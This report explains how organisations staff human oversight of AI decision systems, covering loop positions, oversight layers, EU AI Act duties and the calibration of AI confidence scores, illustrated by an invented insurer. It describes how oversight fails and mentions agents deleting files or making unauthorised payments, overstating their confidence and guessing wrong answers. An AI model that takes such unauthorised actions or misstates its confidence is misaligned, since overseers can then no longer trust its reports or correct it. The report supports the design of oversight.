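# Workforce roles for managing AI decision systems: who monitors outputs, judges confidence and decides when to intervene

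## What it means to manage an AI decision system

An AI decision system is software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to make a decision or take an action, with or without a person's approval. Examples include fraud filters that block card payments and programs that shortlist job applicants. The term also covers AI agents, which use tools such as databases and email to carry out a task in several steps without instruction at each step. Organisations that rely on these systems still need people to manage them, and that work has three parts.

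Monitoring outputs means comparing what the system produces with a standard, such as a written rule, a performance target or the decision a competent professional would have made. Judging confidence means working out how far to trust a particular output. Many systems attach a confidence level to each output, a number that expresses how likely the output is to be right. Intervening means changing what the system does, from correcting one output to suspending the whole system. An overseer is anyone whose job includes monitoring an AI decision system and intervening in it. A reviewer is an overseer who checks individual cases, and the system makes a referral when it sends a case to a reviewer.

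In an invented example that later sections build on, an insurer uses an AI decision system to settle claims. The system decides 2,000 claims in a ten-hour day, or one every 18 seconds. Without human help, it gets 90% right, which leaves 200 wrong decisions a day. Some refuse valid claims, and others pay claims the policy does not cover. The wrong decisions look much like the right ones. The insurer needs people who can find a good share of the 200 errors, at a cost it can afford, without overturning the 1,800 correct decisions.

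### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists usually describe an overseer's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. Much of this vocabulary comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished robots that use force only on a human command (human in the loop), robots that act while an operator oversees them and can override them (on the loop) and robots that act with no human input (out of the loop). In an office, the equivalents are a person who approves each decision, a person who watches the system and can stop it, and a person who only audits decisions afterwards.

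*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates the first two more sharply, by what happens if the person does nothing. A person in the loop is a "gate", because no decision is made without their approval. A person on the loop is a "switch", because the decision goes through unless they act. An influential older scale of automation puts these arrangements at neighbouring levels, so that a short time to veto counts as only slightly more automated than a request for approval. Baum and Laux regard the difference as one of kind. It matters for staff rotas, because work piles up and somebody notices when a gatekeeper is off sick, but if the person at the switch is absent, every error goes through while the system appears to be running normally.

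| Overseer's position | If the overseer does nothing | At the insurer | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | No decision takes effect | A claims handler approves every payment and refusal | Slow, and approval becomes a formality when volume is high |
| On the loop | The decision takes effect | A supervisor watches a live display and can block a payment or halt the system | Depends on sustained attention, which fades |
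| Out of the loop (audit only) | The decision has already taken effect | An auditor reads a sample of last month's claims | Finds harm to individual customers late |

The weaknesses in the table come from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which calls the last row "over the loop", meaning that people set the system's objectives and review its performance in aggregate. Baum and Laux instead classify the auditor's periodic review as a delayed form of being on the loop, because the auditor can still change how the system treats future cases. Because the labels are unsettled, a job description that relies on them alone will mean different things to different readers.

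The overseer's role depends in practice on whether they can act before a decision takes effect. If the insurer holds all payments until six in the evening and a reviewer reads through them at four, the reviewer can still stop a wrong payment, even though the system made its decision hours earlier. Baum and Laux would count this as live oversight with a delay. If the money leaves at noon, the reviewer is an auditor, because by four the payments have already been made.

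Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed a real case of after-the-fact review for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI learning assistant that chatted with 159 students. Each week, long after the students had read the assistant's answers, the tutors read anonymised logs of at least five conversations and wrote feedback on its behaviour. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before exposing students to changes based on it, so the tutors' comments were incorporated into the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. The study is small and covers only one course, but Faas and colleagues expect this kind of work to become common because people can review far more activity from logs than they can watch live.

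*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates the gate as the strongest arrangement but warns that it decays into rubber-stamping under pressure of volume. Baum and Laux argue that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight at all, and that a well-prepared person at the switch may protect the public better. At the insurer, an employee who clicked "approve" every 18 seconds would formally be in the loop but could not have read a single claim properly. A person on the loop can provide just as little oversight. Human Rights Watch treated weapons under very limited supervision as being, in effect, out of the loop. An assessor should therefore find out what the overseer has time to read and the power to change, whatever the post is called.

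Most people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human approval as today's default, and many expected a move towards supervision as confidence in the systems grows. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted humans in the loop at the start and then gradually released from it. The exception was a defence-surveillance project, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions however good the technology becomes.

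An organisation can use different positions for different decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the position to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect a vulnerable person, and supervision for the rest. Referral produces a similar mixture. When the insurer's system refers a claim, that claim needs the reviewer's approval. Other claims go through by default, and unless somebody is watching them live, only an audit will find the mistakes.

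### From control rooms to AI agents

People managed other automated systems long before AI, and engineers call this work supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defined it as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. The systems in question were aircraft, ships, power stations and chemical plants. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, in which a supervisor gives general directions and subordinates work out the details and send back a summary.

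They describe the work as a cycle of five steps in which the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes when necessary and learns from the experience to plan better. At the insurer, planning would include deciding which kinds of claim the system may settle, and learning would include changing that list after, for example, a month of bad decisions on flood damage. The supervisor makes small adjustments constantly while monitoring but uses lessons to revise the plan only at long intervals.

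The same report discusses judging confidence under the heading of trust. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that operators act on how trustworthy they believe a system is, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator who trusts a sound system too little wastes time checking parts that work. Operators need an accurate sense of when the system will fail so that they can divide the work sensibly between themselves and it.

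In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation in process plants and on flight decks leaves the operator to monitor whether the automatic system is working correctly and, if it is not, to take over or call someone more experienced. The irony is that the company installed the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check it. A computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can only judge at a more general level whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. Even that may be impossible if the company bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate. Operators also lose skill at work they no longer do.

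AI presents all of these difficulties and adds others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) singles out that AI outputs are probabilistic and opaque, that performance changes over time, and that newer systems act more independently.

When a system's outputs are probabilistic, the overseer has no clear standard to check them against. A plant operator can often compare a temperature with a target band on the display, but the insurer's system produces a judgement that is probably right, and no gauge shows the correct answer for that claim. A single mistake is also weak evidence of a fault, because a system that is right on 90% of claims gets one in ten wrong when it is working as usual.

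Drift is a change in a model's performance after an organisation starts using it, and it can happen even if nobody changes the software. If a new type of fraud appears, or a storm brings in claims unlike those in the training data, the insurer's 90% may fall while the system keeps producing decisions at the same rate. Someone has to keep measuring the figure because a test before launch only measures performance under the conditions at that time.

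The control computers Bainbridge described already worked too fast for their operators, but agents also give overseers far more to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces how the material has grown. Overseers of earlier AI systems mostly checked one output at a time, such as a risk score. Generative AI, which produces text or code, gave them long outputs with no single correct answer to check against. An agent adds a stream of plans, tool calls and intermediate results, and produces them faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Some of these steps may do harm even when the final result looks fine, such as deleting files or making unauthorised payments. The paper argues a position, that current agent design wears down the overseer, but Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also accepts in its *Model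 AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

One response is to set some controls before the system acts. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, which works too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment. A person can, however, adjust its sensitivity beforehand and revise the setting based on results. The insurer could similarly cap the sum that the system may pay without approval. This would reduce the need for people to watch outputs but not remove it, because a cap does nothing about the many small claims beneath it.

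### What oversight has to achieve

Gaube and colleagues drew up a working definition of human oversight after a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They define it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

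Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to name the people responsible and train them, rather than assume that whoever uses the software will monitor it. Those people need both enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. The work may also be spread across several posts, which Gaube and colleagues arrange in real-time, systemic and compliance layers. Oversight is judged by its effect on harm, so a count of completed reviews does not show that it is working; the insurer could review 500 claims a day and still miss most of the bad ones.

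Gaube and colleagues set out three aims for oversight, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover.** A person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the insurer, the system might stop at a claim with unreadable documents and pass it to a claims handler, who then needs enough grasp of the case to continue safely.
- **Error detection.** The overseer identifies outputs that are wrong and decides whether to override them. This is harder because the system may have raised no alarm. The insurer's reviewers would be looking for 200 wrong decisions among 2,000, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, works against them.
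- **Joint performance better than either alone.** The overseer corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones in place, so that people and system together do better than the system would by itself and better than the people would by themselves. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy.

The last aim is demanding because overseers make errors too. The insurer ends the day with 1,800 right decisions, plus the wrong ones that reviewers correct, minus the right ones that they overturn. If reviewers corrected 60 wrong decisions and overturned 60 right ones, they would have found nearly a third of the system's mistakes, but the insurer would still be right on 90% of claims.

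## Dividing the work: posts, authority and legal duties

A reviewer who corrects one wrongly refused claim has helped one customer. If the system has begun refusing every claim of that kind, somebody else has to spot the pattern, and somebody has to decide whether the insurer must repay people or inform a regulator. These jobs need different information and different powers. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers:

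- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs. The overseer corrects, blocks or overrides an output before it does harm, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-written report on one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns across many outputs, often over days or weeks. The overseer looks for drift or for worse treatment of one group, and can have the system retrained or change the way people work with it.
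- **Compliance oversight** enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to insist that the supplier retrain a model.

Overseers in every layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They can intervene by passing the problem to another layer. The layers describe roles, so one person can work in several. A radiologist might override a tool's finding for one patient and also report a run of similar errors to the hospital's technical staff.

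### Air traffic control and hiring

Gaube and colleagues applied the layers to four fields, including air traffic control and hiring. Teams of co-authors who knew each field wrote the cases. The cases illustrate how to divide the work but do not test how well a division performs.

In the air traffic case, software predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecasts flight paths and recommends ways to avoid collisions. In the hiring case, applicants record answers to interview questions, and software transcribes the recordings and scores each applicant's fit with the job from 0 to 100.

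| Case and layer | Who oversees | What they see | What they may do | To whom they escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic, real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Collision alerts and predicted paths, which they compare with radar; supervisors also see the load on each sector of airspace | Accept, change or override a recommendation; switch off a faulty function; supervisors can merge or split sectors | Controllers to supervisors; both to technical staff |
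| Air traffic, systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers, developers and data scientists | Accuracy rates, error patterns, incident reports and replays | Retrain or update the software; switch to a backup after a serious incident | Management, safety and legal teams |
| Air traffic, compliance | Compliance officers, safety assurance staff and auditors | Audit findings, incident reports and gaps in the records | Demand evidence, order corrections, suspend a system or a person | The aviation regulator |
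| Hiring, real-time | The hiring manager | Audio quality and transcription errors for one applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant personally | The technician and the compliance officer |
| Hiring, systemic | A technician | A dashboard of accuracy and fairness measures | Warn the others; stop the scoring software | The hiring manager and the compliance officer |
| Hiring, compliance | A compliance officer | Problems that the others report | Judge whether a problem is one of fairness; stop the scoring software; propose a remedy | The technician and the hiring manager |

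The hiring case shows why one layer of oversight is not enough. Poor audio makes the transcript less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and a bad transcript can lower the applicant's score. The hiring manager can notice a garbled transcript and disregard that applicant's score. Only the technician, who sees results for whole groups, can tell that applicants with a certain accent score lower on average. The compliance officer has the training to judge whether the gap is a fairness issue.

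Air traffic control has a more elaborate division of work. Controllers oversee the software while guiding aircraft, by deciding whether to accept or override each recommendation. Supervisors work in two layers, balancing the load between sectors during a shift and collecting reports of recurring errors from several controllers. Safety engineers turn the controllers' complaints into technical specifications. To make errors traceable, the software logs intermediate values, such as the wind estimate behind a predicted path. In most organisations, a software change often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it.

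When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles in the hiring case, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse across two formally designated overseers, because each could assume the other would act. They do not identify the pair, but the technician and the compliance officer are plausible candidates, since both may stop the scoring software at their own discretion. The air traffic case lists a similar danger, that oversight will fail because responsibilities are unclear between controller and supervisor. An organisation can reduce the risk by naming, for each intervention, one person who must make the decision and a deputy to cover absences.

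### Putting the division in writing

The cases follow a documentation template that other organisations can use. The organisation first describes the task's goals and risks, the AI system and its known ways of failing, and the people who use it and the rules they work under. For each layer of oversight, it then sets out the purpose, any dashboards or alarms, the overseers and the reporting lines. Finally, it records the oversight cycle, including which signals the overseer receives and how often, how they assess risk, what rule or judgement governs the decision, and which interventions they can make.

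The template has separate entries for an overseer's competence, authority, responsibility and intentions. Filling in authority and responsibility separately exposes mismatches, such as a reviewer who is responsible for wrong payments but cannot block them. The template also has entries for ways oversight itself can fail, including late data. If the insurer's dashboard updated only overnight, a fault that began at the start of the day could affect all 2,000 claims before the supervisor saw it.

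Gaube and colleagues advise users to treat the entries as examples and leave out layers that do not concern them. They also found that detailed answers required people who do the task, people who understand the technology and people who know governance and ethics. A compliance department working alone would therefore probably produce a document with little detail.

Overseers want this clarity too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with experts in psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They were told that university rules required a person to check the marks and identify errors, but they had to find their own approach. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective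 and frustrating. They identified four needs, including a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks. The groups were small and the task was brief, but employees who are only told to "oversee the AI" face the same problem.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

A person can hold a well-described post and still be unable to do the job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions.

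**Causal power** means that the overseer's actions can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't give the overseer this power, and neither does objecting in a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". The power needed depends on the task. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that rates university applicants may need only the right to disregard its ratings and report problems to the supplier.

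**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. An overseer with only a few seconds to react to a warning may lack this knowledge. A doctor with little experience of a disease may also lack it, and so be unable to tell that the system's diagnosis is wrong. The overseer needs only enough knowledge to reduce the risk.

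**Self-control** means being able to choose a course of action and carry it out. An overseer who is severely short of sleep lacks it, and others can lose it because the job is monotonous. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

**Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. An unmotivated overseer fails this condition, and a malicious one can do active harm. For example, a racist overseer of an admissions system could overturn high rankings for applicants of colour.

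Conflicting duties can undermine an honest employee's good intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the manager can correct unfairness only by inviting people who appear less suitable. The hiring manager in Gaube and colleagues' case has a related problem, overseeing the scores while also answering to a group leader for filling posts quickly. The insurer would create such a conflict if it paid reviewers a bonus for closing claims quickly or keeping payouts low.

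Paperwork can also discourage intervention. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report whenever they override the system may accept a bad output if they doubt they can justify the change. The insurer could reduce this pressure by also asking reviewers to explain a sample of the decisions they accept.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, though they warn against treating this as a legal test. An employer who withholds the power to act therefore has a weak case for blaming the overseer. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice about what to do felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had a choice. The experiment measured perceptions,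 but it suggests that removing an overseer's real options may also weaken their sense of understanding the situation.

### New titles and existing jobs

Several job titles have appeared for this work. *What is the future of work?*, an article by Ono on the World Economic Forum's website, describes two.

An **AI work architect** decides which parts of a job AI should do, which it should support and which should stay with people. The architect also sets risk limits, approval points and escalation paths. Much of this happens before the system starts, when the organisation designs the task and its oversight. Redesigning the task once the system is running is part of the systemic layer.

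An **AI steward** checks outputs against expert knowledge and conditions on the ground, then decides whether to accept, modify, reject, stop or escalate. This is mainly real-time oversight, but the steward also supports the systemic layer by reporting lessons that help others redesign the work.

**AI agent manager** has no settled definition, but the title generally refers to someone who assigns work to a group of AI agents and answers for the results. The manager exercises real-time oversight when checking an agent's work before it takes effect, and systemic oversight when changing the agents' instructions or access after repeated errors.

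Ono expects the architect and steward roles to become either dedicated posts or parts of existing jobs, but the article is one executive's opinion and gives no figures on how many organisations have created these roles. In the hiring and air traffic cases, most overseers hold jobs that existed before the AI system, such as hiring manager, compliance officer or controller. The newer work is mostly in the systemic layer, where data scientists study which recommendations controllers reject and some controllers learn technical skills.

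On this evidence, stewardship should usually be added to an expert's existing job. The architect's work can go to the manager who already runs the process, unless the organisation has enough AI systems to justify a full-time post. A team leader can also manage agents until that takes up most of the working day. The employer has to remove other work to give people time for these added duties.

### What EU law requires of overseers

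The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider of a system from its deployer. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU.

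**Article 4**, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, whatever their risk. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, reduced this to a duty to take measures that support its development. Employers do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

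**Article 14** applies to high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, the person assigned must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
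- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure

Sterz and colleagues compared this list, in its near-final 2024 text, with their four conditions. The powers to override and stop correspond to causal power and self-control, and the points on understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. They found little in the list that matches fitting intentions, because the law regulates conduct more than motives. An employer could therefore satisfy the list and still appoint someone with a conflict of interest. The list also omits the system's input, which an overseer may need to understand just as well as its output.

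Article 14 sets a minimum number of people for one situation, remote biometric identification. When a high-risk system identifies someone from data such as their face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. The text published by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, includes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

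**Article 26** requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which has the same wording. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to consider that its use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so at least one post must carry the power to suspend it.

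*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that teams often offer an organisation chart as proof that they have met Article 26. A chart shows who people report to, but not what training, authority or support they have. Gaube and colleagues' template, once completed, would be better evidence, particularly with training records and a log of past interventions.

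The 2026 amendment left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but postponed both, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 for high-risk systems in regulated products where other EU law gives equivalent protection. This power does not extend to Article 26, so a hospital could still have to assign competent overseers to a medical device even if the Commission relaxed the manufacturer's design duties.

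### Rules for trading, consumer decisions and drones

Other laws describe oversight posts in more detail. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 covers investment firms whose software places orders on financial markets. Firms must employ enough skilled staff. The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that does not answer to that trader must both monitor trading in real time. Alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, through what the regulation calls a "kill functionality". Compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality or direct contact with someone who does.

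In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules for businesses that rely on the output of automated technology, without human involvement, to make decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision, so someone who approves a decision every 18 seconds would not qualify. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

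The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long required small commercial drones to have a certified remote pilot in command, who may operate only one drone at a time without a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules for flights beyond the operator's sight, in which automation does most of the flying. Under the proposal, an operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and a flight coordinator would oversee individual flights and be able to intervene. Drone operators should check the rule in force before writing job descriptions, because the final rule may differ from the proposal.

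| Rules | Competence | Authority | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Necessary competence and training | Override outputs and stop the system, where proportionate | Two people to confirm a remote biometric match, with exceptions |
| EU algorithmic trading | Technical knowledge of the systems, the trading strategies and the legal duties | Cancel all unexecuted orders; risk and compliance staff can challenge traders | "Sufficient" staff; the trader and a separate risk function both monitor |
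| California automated decisions | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Make or change the decision | None |
| US drones | Certificate for remote pilots; none proposed for the two new posts | Remote pilot has the final say over a flight; proposed flight coordinator can intervene | One drone per remote pilot without a waiver |

Except for the limit on drone pilots, these rules do not cap one person's workload, so the insurer has to calculate how many reviewers it needs.

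### Posts at the insurer

The insurer should first record whether its claims system is high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not claims settlement. The IAPP article nevertheless names insurance claims routing as a use that needs closer analysis than a simple chatbot, and it advises keeping an approved note of the reasons for any classification. Even if the insurer concludes that its system is not high-risk, Article 26 is a useful standard for designing the posts.

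If the insurer bought the system, the supplier will be responsible for some of the systemic work. In Gaube and colleagues' case on automated insulin pumps, for example, clinicians adjust a patient's settings, while the manufacturer updates the software. The insurer would need a named contact at the supplier and a contract that sets a deadline for responding to faults.

The table below assigns each intervention to one post, so that nobody can assume a colleague will act. The compliance officer does not report to the head of claims, for the same reason that a trading firm's risk managers do not report to its traders. A senior technical leader holds the top post, with the expertise and rank to approve the system's deployment, set its thresholds (the confidence levels below which it refers a claim) and order its suspension.

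| Post | Layer | New or existing | What they see | What they may do alone | To whom they escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewer | Real-time | Duty added to an experienced claims handler's job | The referred claim, its documents and the system's proposed decision | Confirm or change the decision on that claim | Shift supervisor, if several claims show the same fault |
| Shift supervisor | Real-time | Duty added to a claims team leader's job | A live display of payments, refusals and waiting referrals | Block a payment; halt the system during the shift | Model analyst for the cause; senior technical leader after any halt |
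| Model analyst | Systemic | New post | Accuracy by type of claim, reviewers' corrections and customer complaints | Send all claims of one type to reviewers; request a repair from the supplier | Senior technical leader |
| Head of claims | Systemic | Existing post, with the AI work architect's duties added | The analyst's reports, costs and reviewers' workload | Change reviewers' instructions; remove a type of claim from the system | Senior technical leader |
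| Compliance officer | Compliance | Duty added to an existing post | Audit samples, the incident log, and records of overrides and halts | Demand evidence; order the correction of past decisions | Senior technical leader for a suspension; the board and the regulator for serious breaches |
| Senior technical leader | Above all three | Existing senior post | Reports from the other posts | Approve deployment; set thresholds; suspend or restart the system | Chief executive and board |

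## Reading outputs and confidence levels

Everyone who oversees the insurer's system has to judge how far to trust its decisions. Each decision comes with a confidence level. A level of 0.80 suggests that eight in ten such decisions are right, but the true share may be much lower. Overseers therefore need to know how the system produces these levels and how often past decisions at each level were right.

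### Where a confidence level comes from

Developers commonly use one of four methods. Some involve a language model, which generates text by predicting it piece by piece.

| Method | How it works | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model probabilities | The system reports the probability it calculated for its chosen answer | How strongly the model favoured that answer, at almost no extra cost | Whether the answer is true; in a language model, the figure partly reflects how predictable the wording is |
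| Stated confidence | A language model writes a percentage, or a word such as "likely", with its answer | A rough ranking of cases, even if the supplier hides the model's probabilities | A reliable probability, unless someone has checked past figures against results |
| Agreement across runs | Software puts the same case through the system several times and counts matching answers | Whether the answer is stable | An error that the system repeats every time |
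| Separate scoring model | A second model, trained on past cases with known outcomes, predicts whether the first is right | Which kinds of case have gone wrong before | New kinds of error, or old ones that nobody found |

If the insurer's software ran one claim through the system ten times and got eight refusals, the confidence in a refusal would be 0.80. If the system misread the policy's flood exclusion the same way every time, it would refuse a valid claim in all ten runs and the confidence would be 1.00. The insurer would also pay for ten runs instead of one.

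Getting an AI system to state its confidence is easy, but the figures can be coarse. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 hospital audit cases, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system had to state its confidence as a percentage with its verdict, and nearly all the reports included one. But one system used only five values across its cases, and even the most varied used 36. If the insurer's system used five values, hundreds of claims a day would share the same figure, and a reviewer could not tell which to read first.

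Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method by Damani and colleagues that uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Overconfidence increases the penalty for a wrong answer, which is 0.36 at 0.60 confidence and 0.81 at 0.90. According to the paper, earlier methods of this kind dealt with single answers, and none targeted an agent's eventual success in a long task.

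### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The insurer's figures for a typical day show why an overseer has to check both.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Average confidence | Share right | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 1,600 | 0.97 | 96% | 64 |
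| Below 0.90 | 400 | 0.80 | 66% | 136 |
| All claims | 2,000 | 0.94 | 90% | 200 |

The system is well calibrated in the upper band, where its average confidence is one point too high. In the lower band, it is overconfident by 14 points. A reviewer who took 0.80 literally would expect 80 wrong decisions among those 400 claims, but there are 136.

The score still discriminates fairly well between right and wrong claims. The lower band holds a fifth of the claims but 68% of the errors, and a claim there is more than eight times as likely to be wrong as one in the upper band. The insurer can therefore use the score to decide where to look for errors, even though it understates the error rate in the lower band.

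Analysts often reduce each property to one number. The expected calibration error, for example, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of cases in each. The insurer's figure is 0.036, or 3.6 points, which looks small because the upper band has more cases and outweighs the larger gap in the lower one. An overseer should therefore ask for the figures band by band.

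The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A score that ranks decisions no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks them perfectly has an AUROC of 1. If the insurer knew only which band each claim fell into, the AUROC would be about 0.77.

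A system can also be well calibrated but useless for finding errors. If the insurer's system gave every claim a confidence of 0.90, its calibration would be perfect, because 90% of its decisions are right. But its AUROC would be 0.5, so reviewers might as well pick claims at random. A system that gave 0.99 to every right decision and 0.95 to every wrong one would rank them perfectly, but anyone who read 0.95 as the probability of being right would be badly misled, because every decision with that score would be wrong.

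Poor calibration is usually easier to repair. Once the insurer knows that claims averaging 0.80 are right 66% of the time, it can lower the displayed figures to match. This does not improve discrimination, which needs a better signal, because the claims stay in the same order. Lowering the figures can, however, move claims across a fixed cut-off, as *Last Step Matters* (2026) points out, so the insurer would have to revise any cut-off at the same time.

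Systems with similar accuracy can differ in how well their confidence identifies errors. In the hospital audits, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Chatrath and colleagues calculated that people would need to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's to reach the same overall reliability, assuming reviewers resolve 90% of cases correctly. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss the difference in staffing costs.

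To produce a table like the insurer's, someone has to establish the right decision for a sample of claims, which experienced claims handlers can do without seeing the system's answer. The sample must include both bands, because an insurer that checked only low-confidence claims would miss the 64 errors a day in the upper band. The analyst must also define "right" beforehand, for example by deciding whether a valid claim paid at the wrong amount counts as an error. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that this choice can substantially change which method of measuring confidence appears best.

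### Overconfident agents

Recent tests found much worse calibration in agents than in the insurer's example. *Last Step Matters* compared agents' stated confidence with their results on long tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but the success rate was 31%. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still more than twice the success rate.

The expected calibration error was 0.46 halfway through a task and 0.34 at the end. Both figures almost exactly equal the gap between average confidence and the success rate, which implies the agents were overconfident at practically every confidence level they stated. Early confidence also only weakly predicted which tasks would fail. A supervisor who checks an agent halfway through a long task should therefore not treat high confidence as a reason to stop watching.

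*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* tested three ways of getting confidence scores from agents, and all three gave scores higher than the actual success rate. The paper suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. It concludes that the scores help to rank cases but should not be read as probabilities until someone recalibrates them. An agent's score of 77% is therefore best used only to rank that case against its others, unless the organisation has compared such scores with results on its own tasks.

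### Guessing when a model lacks the answer

When a model does not have the answer to a question, it can decline to answer or guess. At an insurer, declining passes the claim to a person, while guessing may lead to a wrong decision that someone has to find.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on questions they fail to answer correctly, using AA-Omniscience v1.1, a set of 3,000 factual questions with open answers. It defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. The firm also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals.

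The October results for the Gemini and Opus models below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the Fable figures come from the benchmark's own page. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the published scores, treating the net score as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model and effort setting | Right answers | Guessing rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Share right when the answer was either right or wrong |
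|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | about 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | about 5% | about 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | about 48% | 4% | about 2% | about 96% |
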